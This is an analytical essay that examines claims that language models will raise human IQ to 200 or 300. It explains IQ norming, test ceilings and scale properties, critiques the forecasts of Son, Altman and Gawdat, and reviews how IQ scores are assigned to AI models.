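# Could Language Models Raise Human Intelligence to 200 or 300 IQ and Start an Intelligence Explosion?

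## What the claim says and who makes it

Some people predict in interviews, podcasts and technology blogs that large language models will raise human IQ to 200 or 300. The full forecast is that people who work with the models will soon think at a level no human has reached, and that this gain will then start a runaway growth of intelligence. An IQ score shows where a person's test result falls within a human population. The average is 100, and one standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, is 15 points. An IQ of 200 would therefore be more than six and a half SDs above the average, and an IQ of 300 more than thirteen.

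A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable numerical settings rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Developers first train it to predict the next word or part of a word in a passage, using a procedure that adjusts the settings to make the right answer more likely. They then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. IEEE Spectrum described the main purpose of many LLMs as producing text that readers can hardly tell from human writing, and gave this as a major reason why the models are hard to compare. Engineers can rate a processor by how many instructions it executes per second, but there is no such unit for the quality of an answer, and IQ appeals to forecasters partly because it seems to supply one.

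Scaling a model means making it larger, training it on more data and using more compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. A model with ten times as many settings, trained on ten times as much text, takes roughly a hundred times the calculation to train. Developers can also use more compute after training by letting the model work longer on each question. In July 2025, Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, asked Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, about diminishing returns from further expansion. Altman replied that if AI became ten times cheaper, people would want to use it "30 times as much or whatever" (The Japan Times, 2025). On those numbers, total spending would triple. That demand is a fair reason to build data centres, but it doesn't show how much more a larger model can do.

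An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which more intelligent systems design still more intelligent ones, at a rising pace. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. The AI researcher François Chollet summarizes the reasoning in AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*. Building a general problem-solving program is itself a problem, so such a program could work on it, perhaps better than people can, and each improved version could improve the next. Chollet then questions the idea, starting with the definition of intelligence it assumes. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* focuses on the more practical question of whether a system can reliably redesign and upgrade itself, rather than on labels.

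Intelligence amplification means giving people tools that raise what they can do mentally, which is different from an intelligence explosion. The popular claim combines the two by saying that amplified people would start the explosion. But machines might improve themselves without making any person more able, and models that never redesign anything might still help people a great deal.

### The forecasts on record

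The earliest forecast, made more than five years before ChatGPT, was about chips. At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona on 27 February 2017, Son predicted that within thirty years one computer chip would have the equivalent of an IQ of 10,000. "I really believe this," he said (The Japan Times, 2017). SoftBank had recently bought the chip designer ARM for $32 billion, and Son based his argument on transistor counts. He expected a processor to hold more transistors than the brain has neurons by 2018, and thirty times more in thirty years (Total Telecom, 2017). He put the number of neurons at 30 billion, but the usual estimate is nearer 86 billion. A bigger problem is that nobody has a rule for converting a thirtyfold rise in transistors into an IQ of 10,000.

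Reporters also misused IQ as a unit. Fortune (2017) compared Son's 10,000 with the average human's 100, a ratio of 100 to 1. Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, covered the same speech on the same day but wrote of an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human. Neither ratio means much, because an IQ score shows where someone ranks among people, not how much intelligence they have. When Son repeated the forecast in Riyadh later that year, IBTimes UK's *SoftBank wants to kick-start 'singularity', create AI with IQ of 10,000* gave 200 as the IQ of a genius and 250 to 300 as the highest human score on record. All of these figures are well above the maximum score on standard IQ tests.

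By 2024 Son was still using the figure 10,000, but as a multiple of human intelligence. Fortune (2024) reported that he envisioned artificial superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person. AI News gave his timetable as one to ten times smarter than humans by 2030 and 10,000 times by 2035. Even if AI were ten times smarter than humans in 2030, its intelligence would have to increase about fourfold every year to meet the 2035 target, and there is no agreed unit for measuring that increase.

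In February 2025, Altman told Son that models gain about one standard deviation of IQ a year, which he called a "vibe". Taken literally, this means a model that starts at 100 would reach 200 in under seven years and 300 in a little over thirteen. But a gain of fifteen points every year is linear growth, and an explosion requires the yearly gain itself to grow. Altman made that stronger claim separately, in a June 2025 blog post quoted by Fortune (2025): "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Neither remark on its own forecasts an explosion in IQ.

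Also in February 2025, the technology blogger Brian Wang forecast robots with IQs of 200 and 300. The same numbers appear in the popular claim, which is about human intelligence.

Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, does make a forecast about people. Mordi reports that he expects people to be able to "borrow" the equivalent of 400 IQ points through advanced AI by late 2026 or 2027. The AI would extend a person's own thinking rather than make them a biological genius. Mordi names no talk or interview as the source, so the date rests on a second-hand report. The figure has better support, since the published description of The Diary of a CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), an interview with Gawdat dated 1 June 2026, lists among its topics how AI can give a listener "a 400-point IQ boost".

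Gawdat's earlier interviews suggest how this borrowing would work. In The Diary of CEO's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), he compares AI to a car. A person walks at 5 kilometres an hour, drives at 250 or 280 miles an hour, which is eighty or ninety times faster, and walks at 5 again after getting out. He adds that his own startup, which has a few people and many AIs, would once have needed 350 developers. He described a similar partnership two months earlier in Moonshots Podcast's *moonshots ep177 ai debate mogawdat kotler transcript* (2025). He said that Trixie, the AI he was writing a book with, wrote "so badly" without him that it was almost shameful, but wrote very well under his direction. He also said that a human with a computer can beat a computer alone at chess. That was true for some years after Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in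 1997, but chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little.

Gawdat used a much smaller number in that conversation when he discussed machines taking charge. He said that a colleague with 50 more IQ points than you will probably "hold the keys to the fort", and that any further advantage is irrelevant.

The writer Steven Kotler, the other guest, thought it was all massively overhyped. He had written 17 books and used AI all day. He described polishing passages with it until they seemed excellent, then taking them to an editor and failing to get past the second sentence. He said people he knew did better work with AI but took longer to do it. Kotler's evidence and Gawdat's evidence about Trixie are both anecdotes about the models of mid-2025, and they agree that those models wrote badly on their own. Kotler also complained that the people making these forecasts earn a living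 from them. That complaint has some force here, because Son finances AI, Altman sells it, and Gawdat has a book and a startup that depend on interest in it. Their forecasts may still come true, but their confidence is weak evidence that they will.

None of the four forecast that people using language models would reach an IQ of 200 or 300. That version has no known author and circulates in several forms. It may combine Wang's figures, Gawdat's borrowed IQ points and Altman's takeoff.

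### Whose IQ?

"An IQ of 200" can refer to the model's score, the score of a person working unaided, or the score of a person and model together. In an invented example, Ana solves 20 of the 36 pattern puzzles on a test, and a language model solves 34. When Ana can see the model's answers, she gets 33, because she overrules one of its correct answers. A month later, she takes a new test of equal difficulty without the model and solves 20 again.

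The 34 describes the software. The 33 is joint performance, how well a person and an AI system do a task together. Ana's final 20 is her retained ability, how well she does afterwards without the system. Only a rise in that number would justify saying that using the model had made her more intelligent.

Son, Altman and Wang were all talking about the machine's score. *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)*, a page by the AI commentator Alan D. Thompson, also scores machines, and puts the leading models of 2025 at the equivalent of a human IQ of 195 or more. Thompson grants that such scores are "not straightforward", partly because the tests were made for human minds. Gawdat's 400 points are for a person and a model together. Neither he nor Son, Altman or Wang predicts that an unaided person will have an IQ of 200.

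Joint performance may well be what matters to an employer or a research laboratory, which cares about the work and not about who could have done it alone, but it is hard to express in IQ points. The IQ scale is based on the results of people who took the test without help, so a score for Ana plus a model compares an aided person with unaided ones. IQ points also do not add up across people. Peter Diamandis, who hosted the debate between Gawdat and Kotler, opened by joking that there were around 400 IQ points in the room and that he had 40 of them. Three people who score 133 each are not equivalent to one person with an IQ of 400. The idea of borrowing 400 points assumes the same kind of addition, which would take someone from an IQ of 100 to 500, almost 27 SDs above the average.

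### Four steps that can fail separately

For the full claim to hold, four things have to be true:

1. Models gain general ability as developers scale them.
2. That gain can be stated in IQ points.
3. The gain passes to the people who use the models.
4. The gain feeds on itself.

The word "general" matters in the first statement because models could improve enormously at some kinds of work and little at others. Kotler argued in the debate that coding is a bounded problem with a known goal, and that computers have always done well at bounded problems. If he is right, rapid progress at programming is a poor guide to progress at writing a book or running a company. Someone who expects general gains has to show improvement on tasks that differ from those the developers trained for.

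Stating the gain in IQ points also assumes that all kinds of intelligence can be ranked in a single order. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* shows why this matters for claims of exponential growth. A graph of such growth needs a measure of intelligence on its vertical axis. If no single ranking exists, there is no such measure, and whatever is growing exponentially cannot be intelligence, though it could be speed, cost or the number of problems solved. If the assumption is false, that would undermine the figures of 200 and 300 but would not show that the models are weak.

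The claim could be about what people can get done with help or what they can do alone. Ana's 33 is enough to support the first version, but her final 20 refutes the second. Gawdat's car comparison fits the first, weaker version, while talk of "human intelligence" rising to 200 suggests the second.

The feedback could take two routes. Better models could make human researchers more productive, so that they build better models sooner, or the models could do the research themselves, which is recursive self-improvement. The forecasters mostly have the second route in mind. Sabin reports in *There's a New Prediction for the Singularity* that Son forecast in 2017 that AI would be able to improve itself continuously. Gawdat spoke of AI prompting AI without humans, and his example was AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly revises and tests computer programs. An explosion by this route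 would not require anyone's IQ to rise. A large rise in what people can do with AI would not guarantee an explosion either, because each new improvement might be harder to find than the last.

Evidence for one of these statements is easily mistaken for evidence for another. For example, Thompson's 195 comes from scoring models, not people using them, so a commentator would be wrong to cite it as proof that people who use AI now think at genius level. At best, it shows that models have gained ability and, if the conversion is sound, how much that ability is worth in IQ points. To find out whether the ability passes to people, researchers would have to test them as in Ana's case, first alone, then with the model, and then alone again.

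## Working out what an IQ of 200 or 300 means

Ana's 20 right answers are a raw score, which becomes an IQ only when someone compares it with other people's scores. The size of that comparison group limits how high a meaningful IQ can be.

### From right answers to an IQ score

A test publisher first gives the finished test to a norming sample, a group that matches the national population in age, sex, education and other traits. The WAIS-5 is the newest edition of the adult Wechsler test, which belongs to the most widely used family of IQ tests in the world. Its norming sample had 2,020 people, with 180 in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band from 70 to 90, according to *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024).

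The publisher ranks the raw scores within each age band and gives each rank a place on the normal curve, the bell-shaped distribution in which about 68% of people are within one SD of the average. That place is z, the number of SDs above the average, and the last step is simple:

IQ = 100 + 15z

Suppose 151 of the 180 people in Ana's age band solve fewer than 20 of the 36 puzzles. Ana solved 20, so she did better than 84% of her age band. On a normal curve, 84% of people fall below the point one SD above the average, so z is 1 and Ana's IQ on this test is 115. If only 90 of the 180 had solved fewer than 20, the same 20 right answers would have given her an IQ of 100.

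Full IQ tests combine several subtests. On the Wechsler tests, each subtest has a scaled score with an average of 10 and an SD of 3. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) has tables for the WISC-V, the Wechsler test for children aged 6 to 16. The tables show how much a scaled score depends on the comparison group. A raw score of 41 on the vocabulary subtest gives a scaled score of 24 for a child who has just turned six, 19 for one who has just turned nine and 18 for one who has just turned ten.

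The psychologist then adds up the scaled scores and looks up the total in another table. In a sample *WISC-V Score Report*, a total of 67 becomes an IQ of 97, which is at the 42nd percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 91 to 103, so even near the middle of the scale, where publishers have the most data, one person's score is uncertain by about six points either way.

### How rare a score of 200 would be

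For an IQ of 200, z is (200 − 100) / 15, or 6.67. For 300 it is 13.3. The normal curve gives the share of people who would be at or above each score.

| IQ | z | Rarity | Expected number in a sample of 2,020 | Expected number among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 46 | 180 million |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 | 2.7 | 11 million |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 180 | 5.33 | 1 in 20 million | 0.0001 | 390 |
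| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion | 0.00000003 | 0.1 |
| 300 | 13.3 | 1 in 10^40 | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

If everyone alive took the test, the chance that anyone would score 200 or higher is about one in ten. About one person in 8 billion would score 195 or higher. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, so the curve predicts one or two people at 200 or higher in all of human history. To expect one person at 300, you would need about a million trillion trillion Earths.

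These rarities come from the formula, not from counting people. Publishers assign scores to fit a normal curve, and nobody has checked whether mental ability follows that curve six SDs from the average. That far out, small changes in the assumptions also make a large difference. Some older tests used an SD of 16 instead of 15, which puts a score of 200 at 6.25 SDs above the average and makes it about 1 in 5 billion instead of 1 in 76 billion.

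A norming sample can't settle the matter either. A publisher who tests 2,020 people should expect two or three to score above 145. The publisher would need about sixteen samples of that size to expect one person above 160, and 76 billion people to expect one at 200. The WISC-V's norming sample had 2,200 children, and Raiford and colleagues report that only 16 of them reached 150 on any of the test's combined scores. Each child gets more than a dozen combined scores, so fewer still would have had a full-scale IQ of 150 or higher.

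### Where the tests stop

Every test has a ceiling, the highest score it can give. *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities* (Ruf, 2003) reports that modern IQ tests usually stop at 150 to 160. The WAIS-IV, the previous edition of the adult Wechsler test, stops at 160. The SB5, the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet for children and adults, has the same ceiling, with a normal range of 40 to 160 and a norming sample of 4,800 people, according to Houghton Mifflin Harcourt's *Stanford-Binet Intelligence Scales*.

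Some tests have tables that go higher. Psychologists can calculate an extended SB5 score by hand, up to 225, and the extended WISC-V norms go up to 210. On the normal curve, about 1 in 9 trillion people would score 210 or higher, and about 1 in 25 quadrillion would score 225 or higher. The publishers can't have tested anyone that rare, so the top of each table is an extrapolation. Ruf calls the extended SB5 score experimental and advises psychologists not to expect to see someone above 160.

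Results from the WISC-V tables support that advice. In Raiford and colleagues' sample of 108 highly gifted children, the extended norms raised the highest full-scale IQ from 156 to 162 and the average from 134.9 to 136.3. The extended norms distinguish better between very able children, but the highest score was still far below 200.

Test takers can also run out of questions. The maximum raw score on WISC-V vocabulary is 54. That score is worth 28 scaled points, the top of the extended scale, for a child who has just turned six, but only 23 for a child of eleven and a half, because more children of that age get close to a perfect score. An older child who knows far more words than the test asks about has no way to score higher.

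### The famous scores above 200

People do have documented IQs above 200, but most of those scores come from a different formula. The original IQ was a ratio. A psychologist worked out a child's mental age, which is the age at which an average child does equally well, and divided it by the child's actual age:

IQ = 100 × mental age / actual age

A five-year-old who performs like an average ten-year-old has a ratio IQ of 200. Such a child is very unusual, but not necessarily one in 76 billion. The ratio also stops making sense for adults, because average test performance stops rising with age. The American psychologist Edwin Boring, in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), put the average adult's mental age at about fourteen. The ratio formula would then give an average forty-year-old an IQ of 35, and a forty-year-old with an IQ of 200 would need a mental age of 80, which doesn't correspond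 to any level of test performance.

For decades, psychologists kept using a modified ratio to score gifted children on Form L-M, a version of the Stanford-Binet. Ruf compares it with the SB5, which ranks people in the modern way. A few people in the SB5's norming sample had scored above 200 on Form L-M, but none scored above 148 on the SB5. In a separate list of 23 gifted children and young adults, one boy scored 203 on Form L-M and 144 on the SB5. Some of that drop is expected when people with extreme scores take a second test, because good luck on the first doesn't usually repeat. But Ruf attributes the inflated scores mainly to the ratio formula.

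Ruf also thinks that the IQ of nearly 200 often given to Einstein is an estimate of a ratio IQ. Comparing such a figure with a modern score, or using it to show that humans can reach 200, confuses two different scales that are both called IQ.

### Why 200 is not twice 100

Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale, did not think it measured intelligence. *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (Michell, 2012) points out that Binet said it only classified people within a hierarchy of intellectual qualities. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), the journalist Walter Lippmann warned that because the results are numbers, people easily mistake the test for something like a foot rule or a pair of scales.

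Psychologists now describe this problem in terms of types of scale. Student and Read (2025), in *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, explain three of them:

- An ordinal scale gives only an order. The Mohs scale of hardness ranks minerals by which can scratch which, and the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9.
- An interval scale has equal steps. Four degrees Celsius is the same difference anywhere on the thermometer, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is not the absence of heat.
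- A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. Two metres is twice one metre.

Calling an IQ of 200 "twice as intelligent" as an IQ of 100 requires a ratio scale, but IQ has no true zero. The difference between one score and the next may not be the same across the scale either. In *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018) treat IQ scores as ordinal at best, and criticize a method for diagnosing learning disabilities because it requires the scores to have properties they lack.

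The same objection applies to forecasts of IQ growth. Moving from an IQ of 100 to 115 takes someone past about 2.7 billion of the world's 8 billion people, while moving from 185 to 200 takes them past about 60. Both gains are 15 points, but nobody knows which needs the larger increase in ability. So a graph of IQ rising by 15 points a year looks like steady growth only because of how test publishers number the ranks.

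Item response theory, a family of statistical models for test answers, offers a way to build better steps. It estimates how able each person is and how hard each question is, and puts both on the same scale. The simplest version is the Rasch model:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

Here P is the chance that a person answers a question correctly, θ (theta) is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. One more unit of ability raises it to 73%, and two raise it to 88%. Each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, for any question and any starting ability, so a unit means the same thing everywhere on the scale.

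This works only if real answers fit the model, and Student and Read note that researchers rarely check. One part of the check is that people with higher total scores should do better on every question, apart from chance. In an invented example from Student and Read, 72% of people with a total score of 9 get a question right, but only 69% of those with a total of 14 do. That reversal could be chance or a sign that the steps aren't equal. In their simulations, the full check worked consistently with 1,000 test takers but often missed problems when there were only 250.

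The SB5 has a scale of this kind alongside its IQ scores. The average two-year-old scores about 430 on it, the average ten-year-old 500 and the average adult about 520, although all three have an IQ of 100. Scores also correspond to particular tasks. For example, a child who scores 485 can typically recall the last words of several sentences, and someone who scores 510 can solve a word problem about measuring water with pint cans. A psychologist can use such a scale to see how much a child has improved. IQ doesn't show this because it compares the child with a new age group every year.

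Even this scale would not make an IQ of 300 meaningful. It has no true zero, and according to the review *All metrics are equal, but some metrics are more equal than others*, researchers disagree on whether such scales have a real unit. Measuring very high ability on them also requires hard enough questions. In the Rasch model, someone whose ability is five units above the hardest question gets it right 99.3% of the time, and someone ten units above gets it right 99.995% of the time. On a test of ordinary length, both would probably get full marks, so their scores would not show the difference in ability.

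### What the tests have in common

People who do well on vocabulary questions also tend to do well on number problems, memory tasks and pattern puzzles. IQ tests would be much less useful if these scores were unrelated. If two tests have a correlation of 0.5, people who score two SDs above average on the first will average about one SD above average on the second.

The general factor, or g, summarizes this pattern. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) describes one way to find it. Researchers give many people a varied set of tests and plot each person as a point, with one axis for each test. Because the scores tend to rise together, the points form a stretched cloud, and a person's g is their position along its longest axis. The result depends on the choice of tests, and Hsu puts the correlation between reasonable versions of g at about 0.7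 to 0.8.

Boring was cautious about interpreting this common factor. He proposed that measurable intelligence should at first mean only the capacity to do well in an intelligence test: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a narrow starting point that later evidence could extend, though people often quote it as a joke or an admission of defeat. He also said no test measured pure intelligence, since every question also needs some special ability. He compared intelligence to the power of an engine and special abilities to the machines it drives. The army had competent surgeons who scored low on its tests, and Boring saw no reason to doubt their value.

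The philosopher Devin Sanchez Curry, in *IQ tests are back and as dangerous as ever*, argues that test makers created some of the agreement between IQ tests by throwing out questions that people who did well on the rest of the test didn't tend to get right. The remaining questions were mostly abstract problems with one right answer. Curry says that scores on these only weakly predict creativity and judgement, and do not predict prudence or social intelligence at all. This selection explains some of the agreement, but not why people who are good at defining words also tend to be good at a task as different as rotating shapes.

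Both accounts suggest that an IQ of 200 would at most be an extreme position on what a particular set of tests has in common, not an unmatched ability to do everything. Because g is derived from differences between people, one person's results can't establish it. Human data can't show whether the abilities of AI systems also line up along one dimension.

### Scores can rise without an equal rise in g

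For about a century, performance on IQ tests in the United States rose by roughly three points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. At that rate, someone with an average score today would get about 130 on the norms of a hundred years ago, and someone with an average score then would get about 70 on today's.

In a passage that Hsu quotes, Flynn says that some skills improved greatly while others hardly changed, and that people became more used to applying logic to abstract and hypothetical problems. He did not conclude that most people in 1900 were intellectually disabled. If g had risen by two SDs, people should have improved at nearly everything. Winter and colleagues describe gains in abstract reasoning and vocabulary alongside a decline in rote calculation. They also find that the Flynn effect has slowed. When 186 people took both the WAIS-IV and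 the WAIS-5, the difference was 1.2 points a decade, and it was the same in a second group of 98 sixteen-year-olds. Both samples are small, and neither covers younger children.

Test publishers correct for rising scores by testing a new norming sample and resetting the average to 100. This can make people appear to have lost ability. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance* found that children's IQs fell substantially when the children switched from a test with older norms to one with newer norms, while those who retook the same edition gained very slightly.

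A forecast that human intelligence as a whole will reach an IQ of 200 only makes sense if it names the norms it uses, such as those of 2023, when testing for the WAIS-5 began. If language models made everyone far more able, the next norming sample would be more able too, and the average IQ would still be 100.

Practice can raise scores as well. In the sample WISC-V report, a total of 67 scaled points gave an IQ of 97, and a child who scored 10 on each of the seven subtests would have a total of 70 and an IQ of 100, so one scaled point is worth about one IQ point near the average. Suppose a boy practises pattern puzzles for a month and raises his score on that subtest from 10 to 16, while his vocabulary, memory and other scores stay the same. His IQ goes from 100 to about 106. He has become much better at pattern puzzles, but there is no sign that his g has changed. Testing him on things he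 didn't practise would help show whether it had.

Ordinary practice usually raises test scores only modestly. Hsu reports that commercial courses raise scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, by much less than one SD. Practice is therefore a poor explanation for a very large rise, but it is a good reason not to assume that every higher score reflects higher general ability.

### The case for scores above 200

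The best defence of such figures is that the formula gives an IQ for any value of z, and a rarity of 1 in 10^40 doesn't prove that a score of 300 is impossible. For comparison, Robert Wadlow was 2.72 metres tall, roughly 13 SDs above the average for men. According to the normal curve, nobody that tall should ever have lived, but the curve takes no account of causes like his overactive pituitary gland. Perhaps something equally unusual could produce a mind 13 SDs above the average.

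Hsu, a physicist, thinks that genes could produce IQs this high. He argues that thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, that each has a tiny effect, and that the effects mostly add up. Coin tosses illustrate the arithmetic. If you toss 10,000 fair coins, you will get about 5,000 heads, with an SD of 50, so 10,000 heads would be 5,000 above the average, or 100 SDs. In the same way, Hsu reasons that if there are about 10,000 variants, a person with the favourable version of every one would be about 100 SDs above the average, which the IQ formula converts to an IQ of 1,600. In his popular version, Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, he gives a looser figure of IQs "of order 1,000".

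Several findings support the idea that genetic effects add up. Relatives' IQs resemble each other roughly in proportion to the genes they share. Hsu gives correlations of 0.77 for identical twins who grew up apart and 0.47 for siblings who grew up together. Breeders have also pushed other traits far beyond their original range. After more than a hundred generations of selection for oil content in maize, the high-oil and low-oil strains differed by about 32 of the original population's SDs.

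But the figure of 100 SDs is too high even on Hsu's own numbers, because it treats favourable and unfavourable variants as equally common. In a more detailed example, Hsu supposes that unfavourable variants are rare, so that an average person has 1,000 of them out of a possible 10,000 and someone three SDs above average has 900. Each SD then corresponds to about 33 variants, and removing all 1,000 from an average person would add 30 SDs, for an IQ of 550. The estimate of 10,000 variants is also shaky, because the signal Hsu found in his data was smaller than the background noise.

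An IQ of 550 would still be far above 200, so the argument depends on whether the effects keep adding up. *Open Problems in Human Trait Genetics* (2021) describes this as not fully settled for human traits and notes that too much of the research has been about height. Evidence from living people also covers only a small part of the range. In Hsu's example, nearly everyone has between 900 and 1,100 unfavourable variants, and he extrapolates from there to zero.

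A small departure from simple addition could greatly change the answer. Suppose that the gain from removing each variant is smaller than the last by 0.3% of the original effect. Removing the first 100 would then raise someone by 2.55 SDs instead of 3, a difference researchers might easily miss. But the gains would stop after about 333 removals, at 5 SDs, or an IQ of 175. If the loss were 0.1% each time, the gains would continue to 15 SDs, or an IQ of 325. Nobody has data that could distinguish these cases at such high IQs.

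The comparison with height and maize has another weakness. Anyone with a tape measure could check Wadlow's height, and chemists can measure the oil content of any plant. IQ scores only rank people against others who have taken the tests, and no test could show that someone had an IQ of 550. Hsu concedes this, writing that it is "not at all clear" that IQ scores mean anything in that range. An IQ of 100 does have a clear meaning, which is doing as well as the average person of the same age on a given test. Freethought Blogs' *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) therefore goes too far in claiming that no one really knows what it means. Scores become hard to interpret only far from that average.

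There is good evidence that differences between high scores matter. Hsu cites a long-term study of children who scored in the top 1% on a test taken by the age of 13. The highest-scoring group scored at the level of one child in 10,000 or above, which corresponds to an IQ of about 156 or higher. They were later 18 times as likely as the lowest-scoring group to earn a doctorate in science or engineering, and six times as likely to hold a patent. The study therefore supports taking scores in the 150s seriously, but it can't show what another 50 or 150 points would do.

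So the defence shows that people more able than anyone in history may be possible. It doesn't establish what an IQ of 200 or 300 would mean. And because Hsu proposes editing genes, it doesn't support the idea that using a language model could raise anyone's intelligence that far.

### A claim that people can check

A forecaster can describe an extraordinary level of ability without IQ, by naming tasks that a person or AI system can do but only one in N experts can. For this to work, the forecaster has to choose the tasks and the group of experts before seeing any results, and give everyone the same time and tools.

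Suppose that 400 research mathematicians each spend a week on a new problem, and two of them solve it. Someone else who solves it under the same conditions has done something that about one in 200 of these experts can do. With only two successes, the true figure could be anywhere from about one in 55 to one in 1,650. If none of the 400 had solved it, we could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 130 can. A single problem might also happen to suit one person, so a serious test would use a set of problems.

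N depends on the task. A person might match one mathematician in 200 at proofs and be no better than the average lawyer at drafting a contract, and averaging those results into one score would hide the difference. N also depends on the conditions, including whether the person works alone or with a model.

This method can't produce a figure like one in 76 billion, because nobody can test that many experts. But some tasks already have a long record of attempts. If specialists have worked on a problem for decades without success, the claim is only that no expert had solved it before, and other specialists can check that by reading the solution.

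## Checking the IQ scores given to AI systems

A tester can give a language model an IQ in two ways. The tester can give the model a test written for people and score its answers like a person's, or convert its results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, into IQ points. The best models of 2025 received IQs of 116, 136 or at least 195, depending on the method.

### Setting a model a human test

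The most widely quoted scores come from Tracking AI, the journalist Maxim Lott's website. Its public test is the free online one from Mensa Norway, a branch of the high-IQ society. The test has 35 visual puzzles, each showing a grid of shapes with one piece missing, and the test taker chooses the piece that completes the pattern.

Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) describes Tracking AI's procedure. Models that can process images receive the original pictures, and the others receive a description in words. When a model refuses to answer, Tracking AI may repeat the question up to ten times, and it scores the latest answer. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported a score averaged over seven runs.

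Lott also wrote a second set of questions and kept it off the internet, so that the answers could not be in the models' training data. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, he wrote it to check the result of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The model had solved 25 of the 35 public puzzles, a better score than about nine in ten people get. On the new questions, it still scored much higher than other models.

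Later scores are higher on both sets. The table combines CryptoSlate's figures for April 2025 with the spring 2026 figures in Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026). The July 2026 scores come from two reports published on the same day, ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) and 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026).

| Date | Public test | Offline test |
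|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 136 (o3) | 116 (o3) |
| April 2026 | 145 (GPT-5.4 Pro and Grok-4.20) | 130 (a GPT Pro model) |
| July 2026 | above 140 (several models) | 136 (GPT-5.6) |

Claude 5 Fable came second offline in July with 130, and the next models scored between 117 and 123. Developers have since released stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the highest possible score for a model may now be above 136.

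News reports often call 130 the start of the genius range, although about one person in 44 scores that high.

### Converting benchmark results into IQ points

In May 2026, Ryan Shea launched AI IQ, a website that places more than 50 models on a bell curve. Shea uses twelve benchmarks in reasoning, programming, academic knowledge and mathematics. He designed a curve for each benchmark to convert a model's score into an estimated IQ, and the overall IQ is an average of these estimates. He lowers the highest IQ that a benchmark can give if it is easy to game or too familiar to current models, so that it can't raise the average too much. At launch, GPT-5.5 ranked first with an IQ in the mid-130s.

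A model's IQ score depends on the curves used to convert its benchmark results to IQs. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems on a mathematics benchmark. To establish that this corresponds to an IQ of 140, someone would have to give the same problems to many people whose IQs are known and find that those who solve 60% have an average IQ of 140. That is hard to do with a benchmark like FrontierMath, because its problems are for professional mathematicians and most people would solve none of them, whatever their IQ. Without such data, one designer could set 60% equal to an IQ of 140 and another could set it equal to 160. If all twelve benchmarks count equally, raising three of the curves by 20 points raises the model's IQ by 5.

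Thompson's figure of 195 or more for the leading models of 2025 also comes from converting benchmark results to IQ scores. *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE* sets benchmark results beside IQ scores for earlier models, such as 147 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 152 for GPT-4. Both scores came from verbal tests, where language models do best.

Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, show how much an AI system's IQ score depends on the choice of test. They adapted parts of the WAIS-IV for six models from 2024, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. GPT-4 Turbo got 136 for verbal comprehension, 150 for working memory and 50 for perceptual reasoning, which covers visual puzzles. The average of the three is 112, but each score is at least 24 points away from it. This is an uneven ability profile, in which an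 AI system exceeds experts at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy. A conversion that starts from the verbal score alone will produce a very high IQ.

Thompson allows for an error of about 5% in each model's result, mainly because of leaked test questions. For a score of 195, the range is about 185 to 205. A score of 185 corresponds to a rarity of one person in 140 million, and 205 to one in 780 billion. Thompson also warns that IQ scales become unreliable above about 155, which is 40 points below the estimate.

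### Extending the line to 200 and 300

Between April 2025 and July 2026, the offline score in the table rose from 116 to 136. That is 20 points in 15 months, or 16 points a year, close to the one SD a year that Altman mentioned to Son. A forecaster can extend the line with simple arithmetic:

years until the target = (target − 136) / 16

An IQ of 200 is projected in 4 years, in the summer of 2030, and 300 in a little over 10 years, in the autumn of 2036. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) also makes projections from public and offline test scores.

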